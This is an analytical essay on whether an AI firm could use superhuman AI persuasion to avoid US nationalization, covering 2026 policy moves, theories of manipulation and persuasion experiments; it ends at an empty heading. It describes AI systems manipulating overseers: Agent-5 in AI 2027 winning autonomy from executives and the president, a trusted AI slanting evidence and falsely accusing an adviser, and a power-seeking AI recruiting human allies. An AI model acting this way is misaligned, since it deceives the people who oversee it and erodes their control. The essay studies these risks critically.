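# Could an AI firm talk officials out of nationalizing it?

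## What the state could do to an AI firm, and the idea of persuasion as a defense

A frontier AI firm builds the most capable AI models of its time, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do in late 2026. Governments take an interest in these firms because their models have military and criminal uses as well as commercial ones. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it judged the model too dangerous to release to the public, largely because of its hacking ability. A government's most extreme response is nationalization, in which the state takes ownership or full control of a private firm, but most of its options are less drastic.

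Some writers on AI expect systems that are more persuasive than any human. A firm that owned such a system might avoid a government takeover by using it to persuade the legislators, regulators and security officials who have power over the firm. How useful this would be depends on what those officials can do and which of them decide.

### From voluntary review to ownership

Since 2024 some writers on AI governance have argued that we should expect soft nationalization, in which the state gains control of a firm step by step through rules, contracts, oversight or part-ownership, without taking it over outright. They think the wrong model is the Manhattan Project, the wartime program in which the US government built the atomic bomb under its own direction, though people often have it in mind when they imagine a government takeover of AI. The government might place monitors inside a firm, vet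 its staff and customers, cap the computing power it uses, restrict what its researchers publish, or buy shares. In their view, officials would choose whichever measure addressed their current concern, and would take full ownership only as a last resort.

Different people hold the different levers in the United States.

| Form of action | What the government gets | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review and pledges | An early look at new models, promises of audits | The White House and the departments it picks; the firm can decline, at least on paper |
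| Export controls | A say over foreign access to a model | The Commerce Department, under existing law |
| Licensing | The power to stop a release | Congress has to create the power; a regulator then uses it |
| Security orders | Vetted staff, secrecy, better-protected computer systems | Defense and intelligence agencies, for firms that hold their contracts; otherwise mostly Congress |
| Equity stake or profit share | Money, and perhaps a voice on the board | The administration and the firm, by agreement; Congress, if the firm refuses |
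| Order under the Defense Production Act | First call on what the firm produces | The president, or a department acting for the president |
| Nationalization | Ownership or full control | Congress, by statute; courts rule on legality and payment |

The last option in that table, taking ownership of an AI firm against its will, is not one a president can carry out without Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorized the seizure. The government would also have to find the money to pay the firm's owners, because the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property.

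The Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defense, is probably the strongest tool available without a new vote in Congress. The government can use it to make a company accept government contracts and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. The original act also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953, so an order under the act today does not give the government ownership. It is much less clear whether the act could make a firm retrain a model, or supply one on terms the firm has refused. The Pentagon raised that question in 2026 when it threatened to use the act against Anthropic.

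Those who expect the softer course also point to the companies' size. Google and Meta are each worth more than a trillion dollars, and both have built their long-term plans around AI. Buying them out would be very expensive, and taking only their AI divisions would start a long fight with shareholders. Critics reply that AI is not an ordinary industry, and that a government would find the money and the lawyers if it believed a private company was about to build something that could decide the country's future. The two views may be compatible, because a frightened government could get what it wanted by controlling a firm without buying its shares. A firm could therefore persuade officials not to nationalize it and still lose its say over what it builds, when it releases its products and who may buy them.

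### Where the United States stood in early December 2026

By December 2026 the federal government had already taken some steps toward control of AI firms, mostly without new law. On June 2 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to share new frontier models with the government for up to 30 days before a wider release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) described it as a major shift for an administration that had largely left the industry alone. Sharing is voluntary, and Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting." *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, identifies this clause as the most important in the order.

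Trump could hardly have gone further by decree. A commentary on the legal site Just Security points out that a compulsory scheme needs a statute, existing or new, and predicts that the courts would quickly block any attempt without plausible statutory backing.

The following week, the administration used a power it already had, export control, to bar foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban "chaotic." Its effect reached well beyond foreigners, since it forced both models out of public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Fable later became available again. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that officials had justified the controls with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation. But Anthropic said it had tested the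 model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe.

OpenAI came under similar pressure. On June 26 it confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of entities that the federal government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House was now choosing which companies could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made. A White House official denied that the administration approves private releases (CNBC, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

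Outsiders cannot easily check that denial, because the administration kept its rules private. It completed a framework for testing models in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed which models the framework covers and who has access to it among the unknowns. Conner and the progressive Center for American Progress both call the arrangement de facto licensing, and the libertarian Cato Institute calls it "a licensing system in disguise." The events of June support this description. A firm may have good reason to wait for approval even if it has no legal duty to do so.

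At the end of September, six AI firms signed an accord with the White House, making commitments on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, treats the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. Within days, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. Its name follows a September 29 order that replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the executive branch. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force and that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

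On December 3 the SI Force met the six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) and agreed on deadlines with them. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls in place and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. This is a mild form of state control, but it gives officials a regular occasion to ask for more and has the companies dealing directly with the head of the intelligence services.

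Congress has been considering stricter measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it organize tests of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the firms deploy them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could stop a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the department, could limit how fast a firm's models gain capability and require human oversight of AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.
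- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would create a full licensing regime. No advanced model could come out without approval, though independent organizations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues see it as in effect writing the administration's current approach into law.
- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, also relies on independent testers. It is the least prescriptive of the bills and sets no binding federal safety standards.

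SAFE intervenes most in how a firm is run. A company under it might keep all its shares while the government decided how quickly its research could proceed, which is nearly the fullest form of soft nationalization. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the draft's other measures would wait 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long at the present pace of AI.

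None of the bills was law in early December, and only SAFE had a Republican sponsor. The House had also been slow with milder measures. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the floor by mid-September. The November midterm elections may change the pace. Democrats won the House by at least 259-173 and the Senate by 56-44, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. Congress has not settled who will take charge. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming House committee leaders lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

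### The case for taking the firms over, and the case against

Outright ownership has advocates too, though few of them hold office. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of each large AI company, and the journalist Spencer Ackerman wants it to take full ownership without compensation. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues that a handful of untrustworthy executives control a technology that may destroy jobs on a vast scale, and that some of their own researchers think could kill everyone. Ackerman treats this as a question of sovereignty, proposes using the DPA, and rejects the example of France in the 1980s, when the state paid industry heavily for what it took. The plan is legally weak, given what the act allows and the compensation the Constitution requires. Its political case is harder to dismiss, because someone who already regards AI executives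 as con men will probably take an eloquent appeal from one of them as further proof.

Adam Thierer makes the opposing case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Thierer objects equally to "hard" nationalization, meaning government ownership, and "soft" nationalization, meaning equity stakes and profit-sharing deals (a narrower use of "soft" than the one above, which also includes rules, contracts and oversight). Thierer argues that competition between firms shows which ideas work, and that a government that co-owned AI companies would end up choosing which firms deserved support and which technical approaches went ahead. Thierer would address the risks through broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. The paper cites reports that senior Trump officials had held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI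 and Anthropic about federal stakes or a share of profits.

Thierer's essay contains much of the case a firm could make against its own takeover. Human advocates already make that case to officials in Washington without AI, so superhuman persuasion would have to add something to arguments they have heard many times.

### How persuasion came into the discussion

The idea that persuasion could protect a firm from its own government combines parts of a prediction by Sam Altman, a report on coups and a fictional scenario, but no single text sets it out. Only the scenario shows a firm's people pushing back as the government tightens its control.

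In October 2023, Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this could "lead to some very strange outcomes." Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, noted that Altman did not explain these outcomes, and collected reactions. Christopher Alexander, an analytics executive, foresaw something like better advertising, with AI learning which content works on people and when. Aiden Buzzetti, the president of an advocacy group, thought a persuasive AI would be no different from a rhetorically gifted human, except that some people might trust a machine more. Phil Siegel, who runs a center for threat simulation, thought some systems had already reached that point and recommended treating them like human experts, with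 respect and questions.

Altman's prediction suggests that if superhuman persuasion arrives early, a firm could have it before its other capabilities alarm the state into acting, though Altman himself said nothing about governments or takeovers. The events of 2026 don't fit this order well, because AI models' skill at hacking brought federal officials into decisions about releases. A firm that acquires a superhuman persuader from now on will be using it on a government that has already started to intervene.

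Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group could use AI, including its ability to persuade, to take over a country, even an established democracy. One danger it describes is that a few company executives or officials might have exclusive access to systems that surpass top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. The report estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of such a system. A company could use those copies to lobby every official and adviser at once, continuously, though Forethought does not develop that idea. The report covers persuasion much less than autonomous weapons, hacking, and AI systems with secret loyalties.

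The Forethought report is about seizing power, which is a different aim from keeping a company private, but the two can overlap. A firm that could steer the officials meant to oversee it would have taken some of their power, whether or not it wanted a coup. The report also gives firms a respectable argument against nationalization. It warns about heads of state as well as chief executives, and it advises governments to avoid merging AI development into a single central project unless other risks make it necessary. A company could sincerely quote that advice to officials, though it might be less willing to quote the report's call for more government oversight of AI companies.

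The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, comes closest to showing officials under the influence of a superhuman persuader. In the darker of its two endings, an AI system named Agent-5, built by a fictional company called OpenBrain, seeks more autonomy for itself. The people it tries to persuade include the company's leaders, the president and the president's advisers. It has learned a great deal about them from internal messages and documents, and it argues like an extraordinarily good corporate lobbyist. Some of them are wary at first, but they are won over because its advice on unrelated matters keeps proving useful. Agent-5 targets the company's executives as much as the politicians, so a firm that relied on such a system to defend its independence might find that the system was serving its own interests.

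In the other ending, the president uses the DPA to shut down the advanced AI projects of OpenBrain's American rivals and move most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The state uses its strongest tool against the companies that are behind, while the leader grows and comes under closer government supervision. Earlier, before the story divides, a leak reveals that OpenBrain's latest model may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. The White House then places government representatives on a joint committee to oversee the company and considers replacing its chief executive. The chief executive stays because the employees protest and the government needs them, without any AI having to persuade officials.

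## What superhuman persuasion means and what the argument assumes

Writers use "superhuman persuasion" to mean very different abilities. Some mean a chatbot that wins over more people than a champion debater would, while others mean a machine that almost nobody could resist. A firm might have the first ability without the second, so the case that persuasion could prevent nationalization depends on which one is meant. It also depends on whether offering the government a deal or threatening the people in charge counts as persuasion, since a firm facing a takeover could do either.

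### Persuasion, bargaining and threats

Jones and Bergen (2024) write in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that people often use language to persuade others to believe, say or do particular things. But a job offer and a robber's demand also use words to change what people do, and few people would call either persuasion.

Persuasion changes how someone sees a choice, for example by pointing out a consequence they had missed, whereas bargaining, bribery and threats change the choice itself by attaching a reward or penalty to one of the options. The philosopher Joseph Raz drew a similar line between coercion and manipulation, writing that manipulation does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018).

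Suppose a firm tells the defense secretary that its best engineers would quit if the government took over. The firm is trying to persuade if this is an honest forecast, but it is making a threat if its executives have organized the walkout and will call it off in return for being left alone.

Some participants in online debates about AI count bribery and blackmail as superhuman persuasion because an AI could be very good at both. That usage would make the argument about nationalization impossible to test, because a firm with a mediocre AI and plenty of cash can buy goodwill too. An online essay, *levels of superpersuasion*, points out that much human persuasion works by giving people what they want, and that intelligence alone does not give an AI money or social status to hand out. An AI firm has both, so when it gets its way in Washington, it may be hard to tell whether its arguments or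 its resources swayed officials.

### Honest argument and manipulation

Persuasion can be honest or manipulative, and philosophers have found it hard to distinguish the two. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, treats manipulation as a way of influencing behavior distinct from both coercion and rational persuasion. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, starts by describing it as getting someone to do something they were not initially inclined to do. A good argument can do that too, so manipulation must differ from honest persuasion in its method.

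On one account, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Subliminal advertising would be the purest case, if it worked as people imagine. On a looser version, manipulation is hidden influence, which the target does not notice and could not easily notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives nagging and guilt trips as counterexamples, since they are manipulative but not hidden.

Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. The manipulator leads someone into a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or a fixation on something that hardly matters. This account covers many cases, but peer pressure and charm can work without tricking anybody. For those cases, a third group proposes that manipulation can also be pressure that falls short of coercion. Their standard example is a patient who is not convinced about a drug but takes it because refusing would upset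 the doctor. An official whose department depends on a company's software might give way to the company for a similar reason. Such pressure is hard to separate clearly from a threat, since the doctor's displeasure is itself a small penalty.

Michael Klenk's account of manipulation, which the encyclopedia also describes, fits AI particularly well. Klenk considers manipulators careless because they use whatever method works, without regard to whether it shows the other person a real reason to agree. A language model trained purely to shift opinions would fit that description even if most of its arguments happened to be sound.

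In the argument about nationalization, superhuman persuasion includes both honest argument and manipulation, because both can change an official's mind. Manipulation is riskier for the firm, because an official who discovers it has a reason to reverse the decision and distrust the company afterwards.

### Four hard cases

Suppose the firm's AI finds a true and decisive argument that a seizure would be a mistake, for example because the government could not keep the models secure from foreign spies. Using this argument would be rational persuasion, and officials ought to be grateful for it. It is less clear that it would take superhuman persuasion. If a dull speaker could get the same result by reading the argument aloud, the AI's contribution was to discover it. The firm could also use this defense only if a seizure really would be a mistake.

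An offer of shares is bargaining, or bribery if the shares go to an official personally. The state may accept the offer without changing its view of nationalization. An equity stake is also a form of soft nationalization, so the firm accepts a smaller loss to avoid a large one. An AI might still persuade officials, for instance, that a tenth of the company is worth more to the country than all of it, and then the outcome would result partly from bargaining and partly from persuasion.

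A slanted briefing in which every sentence is true is harder to classify. It might spend four pages on the dangers of a takeover and one line on the dangers of leaving the firm alone. According to the encyclopedia, merely choosing which information to present might be manipulative. The idea of manipulation as trickery explains why, since readers can pay too much attention to the wrong things without believing anything false. Yet lobbyists write such briefings every day, and officials know it. Who the reader thinks wrote the briefing probably matters most. An official can allow for the slant if the briefing comes from the firm's lobbyist, but has no reason to if the same text comes from an AI tool they rely on for neutral summaries.

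If the firm threatens to publish a dossier of an official's secrets, it is blackmailing the official, however cleverly its AI assembled the material. The official may give in while still believing that nationalization is right. But the firm could also keep the dossier to itself and use it to tailor a message to what the official fears and admires. That would be persuasion, and probably manipulation, since it exploits someone's weaknesses without their knowledge.

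### Three meanings of "superhuman"

By a modest standard, which can be called expert-beating persuasion, an AI is superhuman if it changes minds more than skilled humans do, on average, in the same kind of conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, provide good evidence that this exists. They found that AI systems were more persuasive than world-class debaters and professional canvassers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the word "Superpersuasion" in the title of the newsletter that reported this result (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*). OpenAI has used a lower standard. AiNews reported that the company's persuasion tests defined a model as superhuman if it ranked in the 95th percentile or higher of human responses, a threshold that about one in twenty human responses also meets.

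OpenAI had earlier used the same word for something far more extreme. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded the persuasive power of models on four levels:

- Low: about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- Medium: comparable to typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper.
- High: comparable to a person who changes the direction of a whole country.
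- Critical: able to convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief that runs against their own interest.

The framework called the critical level a "superhuman persuasive threat" and a potential weapon for controlling nation-states. A firm with such near-irresistible persuasion would have little to fear from any official it could talk to. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion this way. In 2025, *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved the subject to other policies, including limits on using OpenAI's tools for political campaigning and lobbying. If a firm with such a rule used its own system to lobby Congress, it would be doing what it restricts its customers from doing.

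Few writers who expect superhuman persuasion expect it to be irresistible. *levels of superpersuasion* considers it unlikely that AI will go beyond matching history's most charismatic leaders and tailoring its appeal to each of a great many people. The essay compares an AI that can only use words to a brilliant chess program with half its pieces missing, which would lose to a mediocre player. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, is more confident that AI will surpass the best human persuaders. But in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he worries that readers will mistake the idea for godlike hypnosis and dismiss it, when it might only be another step or two in the progression from a popular classmate to a good salesman to Steve Jobs. Showing that AI could not hypnotize senators would therefore not refute his view.

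An AI might also gain influence by being right. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, another online essay, argues that it is a mistake to picture persuasion as a salesman working on a customer. In its main example, a politician dismisses an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, then learns to listen after the state has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. When the AI later reports, falsely, that a longtime adviser is disloyal, the politician has no particular reason to doubt this more than the earlier surprising claims that proved true. The author suspects that such an AI often wouldn't need to lie outright, since it could highlight some evidence and ignore the rest.

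This can be called trusted-source persuasion, when a source has been reliable for so long that people have stopped checking it. The adviser's false report would change what the politician does, though one could fairly call this deference to a competent adviser rather than persuasion. Because it depends little on persuasive skill, trusted-source persuasion is not a stronger version of expert-beating persuasion. A system could lose every debate and still have the trust of a whole department because its forecasts were good.

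### The argument in five premises

The argument that persuasion could protect a frontier AI firm from its own government can now be set out as follows:

1. The firm's AI out-persuades any human advocate.
2. The advantage holds with officials, on a matter vital to the state.
3. The AI can reach the officials who matter.
4. Changing individual minds stops the decision.
5. Rivals, exposure and turnover of officials do not undo the effect.

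If all five are true, the firm can talk its way out of nationalization. If any is false, the defense fails, although the government might still leave the firm alone for other reasons.

To outdo every human advocate, an AI needs only expert-beating persuasion, but the experts it must beat include former senators and the best-connected lobbyists in Washington. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that politicians and negotiators might be more persuasive than the people they tested.

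An AI could be more persuasive than any human expert and still not win over enough officials on a vital matter. Suppose the best human lobbyist would change the minds of two officials in a hundred on a question of national security, and the AI would change six. The AI would be three times as persuasive, but the firm would still lose. To be sure of success, the firm would need either an AI that is almost impossible to resist or officials who already trust the AI on questions of this kind. Officials who follow the AI's advice about bridges might not trust it on who should own the company, since they may notice that the AI, or at least its maker, has an interest in the answer.

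To reach the right people, an AI needs access as well as skill in conversation. The experiments used volunteers who had agreed to chat, typically for about 15 minutes, which a cabinet secretary has not done. Near-irresistible persuasion would help, because the AI could persuade the aides who control the secretary's diary. An AI that officials treat as a trusted source would have the least trouble getting access, since they would consult it themselves.

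How persuasive an AI must be to stop a takeover depends on how many officials the firm has to convince. If five officials must all agree to drop the plan, and the AI has an independent 60 percent chance of convincing each one, it will convince all five only about 8 percent of the time (0.6 to the fifth power). Raising the chance with each official to 95 percent raises the total to 77 percent. But if any one of the five could block the plan alone, the same 60 percent chance with each would give the firm a 99 percent chance of convincing at least one. Officials influence one another, so real cases would not match these figures exactly. Still, persuasion better than that of human experts might be enough where a single refusal stops the plan, while a firm that has to convince everyone needs persuasion that is close to irresistible.

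Lasting success is difficult on any reading of "superhuman." A system that persuades better than experts is unlikely to be the only one, and competitors with nearly equal systems may be happy to see the leading firm taken over. Two opposed systems cannot both be irresistible to the same person, so if a rival also had a near-irresistible system, the outcome might depend on which one the person heard last. For a trusted source, the main danger is exposure, since officials could start checking its claims again after one proven slant in its maker's favor. Its influence would probably survive a change of staff better than the other two kinds, as long as the new officials used the same tools.

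Evidence that AI persuades better than experts therefore supports the first premise but leaves most of the others open. The average effect can be large even if some people aren't persuaded at all, and the officials who favor a takeover may be among them. A chat with a stranger about public policy also can't show whether someone would stop checking an adviser's claims after months of good advice.

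### Whether a slight advantage would be enough

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay about an AI that seeks power for itself, offers a way around some of these demands. Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte each won enormous power over a state with human abilities, and the author argues that a system only slightly more capable could do the same through human allies. The argument is a reply to a friend who thinks there is something like an efficient market for power, in which people notice attempts to gain it and push back. The system would pick several ambitious people, help all of them, and put more effort into those who made progress. It could also wait for a crisis, as Lenin did for years, and the author expects AI to cause crises itself, for instance through mass unemployment.

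The essay claims that allies would be easy to find, because some people already wreck their lives under the influence of chatbots. The author admits that those people are probably more vulnerable than average. One reader suggested a less dramatic route, in which a likeable but not especially clever AI wins the affection of several talented people. They might then introduce it to a politician who normally avoids computers, or discredit those who want to act against it.

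A firm could use the same method, and it would start with more allies than a lone AI because it has employees, investors, customers and perhaps former officials on its payroll. Its AI could help each of them make a better case to people they already know, so officials would never have to talk to the AI themselves. A retired general who sincerely believes in the firm can call the defense secretary, who will probably give the general's opinion more weight than anything the company sends. Working through allies makes it easier to reach officials and overcome their suspicion, and it requires only expert-beating persuasion.

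But allies also create problems. The general may want a seat on the board or may repeat the argument badly, and every extra person who knows about the campaign could reveal it. The AI might also win over the firm's own executives, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*. The essay names the leaders of AI companies as the most obvious first targets for a persuasive AI, because they tend to be optimistic about AI and biased in favor of what they helped build.

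The historical examples are also weaker support than they first appear. The essay concedes that most people with Lenin's ambitions fail, but it argues that an AI can back many candidates at once. That works well if failures do little harm. A firm has only one government to deal with, and a clumsy approach to a single official could set off the takeover it was trying to prevent. The firm also can't count on having years to wait, since an alarming incident might leave it only weeks. But it wants far less than a dictator does. It needs officials to leave its ownership unchanged, and a modest advantage in persuasion might achieve that if they were already undecided.

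## How persuasive AI is in experiments with the public

Researchers have tested the first of the five premises, that the firm's AI out-persuades any human advocate, most directly. In most of their experiments, ordinary adults chat with an AI about a political question, and the researchers measure how far the participants' opinions move. The participants are not officials, so the results show how well AI can persuade people who are willing to listen and have no power over the outcome.

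### How the experiments work

Participants typically first rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person to a human or AI persuader, or to a control group that does something unrelated, such as chatting about a neutral topic. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the average difference between the people assigned a persuader and the control group.

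The control group is necessary because people often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice. Suppose average agreement rises from 50 to 63 among people who talked to a persuasive AI, and from 50 to 51 in the control group. The persuasive effect is 13 minus 1, or 12 points. This average doesn't show whether everyone moved by 12 points or a quarter of the people moved by 48 while the rest stayed where they were.

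Some researchers instead count how many people support a policy and report the change in percentage points. Someone who moves from 49 to 51 on the scale can then count as a new supporter, while someone who moves from 10 to 40 does not. Comparing figures from the two kinds of study is therefore risky.

### AI against trained human persuaders

The strongest evidence for the first premise comes from four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues released in June 2026 and revised in November. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results later. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three of them tested attitudes to ten proposals about British policy, in text chats that lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.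 The researchers told the AI models, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, to persuade by giving information, because this had worked best in an earlier study of what makes AI persuasive.

The AI models moved people by about 13 points on average, more than any of the human groups did.

| Human persuaders | Their experience | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
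| 132 ordinary people | None required | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least the semifinals of a major international competition; four were world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours spent studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

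The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win a £1,000 prize. For the coaching study, the researchers gave them a tool that showed the AI's instructions and which of their own conversations had changed someone's mind. They could also pick any moment in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written in their place. After two four-hour sessions, they made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could have been chance.

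The researchers also estimated an effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, in case the averages hid a few people who could match the AI. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, still 4 points below the AI. The best persuader is a relevant comparison for nationalization because the government would not send an average advocate to a meeting about taking over a company.

AI was also better at converting opponents. Among people who initially disagreed with the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans. A firm would find that encouraging, since the officials it most needs to persuade may already favor a takeover. But AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). Officials who work on AI policy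 probably know far more about it than most survey participants know about any of the ten proposals.

The title of the revised paper limits its claim to text-based dialogue. Humans might do better in speech and face-to-face meetings, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. They also point out that the persuaders and their audience were strangers, and that AI's lead may not hold against someone the listener already knows and trusts. A senior lobbyist's main asset is often such a relationship. The experiments therefore support the first premise for written conversation between strangers, but leave open whether it holds when the alternative is talking in person with an old colleague.

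### Why AI did better

AI's lead seems to come mostly from how much it can write. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The coaching study included a version of the AI that was limited to human writing speed and to messages about as long as a debater's. This version did no better than the coached debaters, with an estimated gap of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points.

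The AI restricted to slower, shorter messages made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, those that made more claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones. Participants' sense that a partner had lied to them was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner wrote was false.

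At equal speed and length, then, AI argued about as well as a champion debater who had studied it. This suggests that officials would not face a kind of rhetoric that no human could produce. A human team with a few weeks to prepare could put just as many facts into a written briefing. The experiment didn't allow for this, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages. They acknowledge that this may have slowed the humans down. AI would probably give a firm the greatest advantage in a crisis, when officials had many questions and only a few days to decide.

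Other researchers have found less support for the idea that information is what persuades. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave some models the same kind of instruction to argue from information and told others simply to persuade. The instruction made Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok more persuasive, but it cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from about 20 percentage points to 11. Across 4,790 conversations, opinions moved most when the AI urged people to do something specific, such as calling their representative. Citing sources and numbers made no clear difference. These are correlations, and an AI may suggest action mainly to people who already seem receptive. Still, AI may be able to persuade in more than one way, and limiting the length of its messages might not prevent all of them.

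### Donations and votes

Hackenburg and colleagues used their fourth experiment to test whether AI could also persuade people to give away money, since changing an answer on an opinion scale costs participants nothing. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £820,000 for the charity Save the Children. After chatting with one of the canvassers or with Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity, so the money was real but the amounts were small. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

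Votes are closer to the decisions that matter to a firm. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. About two months before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The AI had instructions to stay polite and factual and to adapt its arguments to the person's stated preferences. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew it would try to persuade them.

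The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris in conversations about policy, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), but more than two points according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

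Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. In the United States, those who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. The gap was 8.4 points for Mark Carney in Canada and 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski in Poland. Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates.

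The effects may have been smaller in America because people had already firmly made up their minds about Harris and Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that the same project produced shifts of more than 10 points in Massachusetts on a less familiar question, a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. If that is the reason, a firm would do best to approach officials before they had taken a public position on nationalization. Once parties or departments were fighting over a takeover, the officials involved would probably hold firmer opinions, as American voters did about the presidential candidates.

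Using facts made the chatbots more persuasive in some of these conversations. When the researchers told the chatbot for the Canadian Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre to avoid facts and evidence, its effect on voting intentions dropped from 7.2 percentage points to 2.5. They found no clear drop for the pro-Carney chatbot. The chatbots also sometimes got facts wrong, and Vargiu and Nai report that those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Officials have staff who can check for errors that a voter may never discover.

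### AI against campaign advertisements

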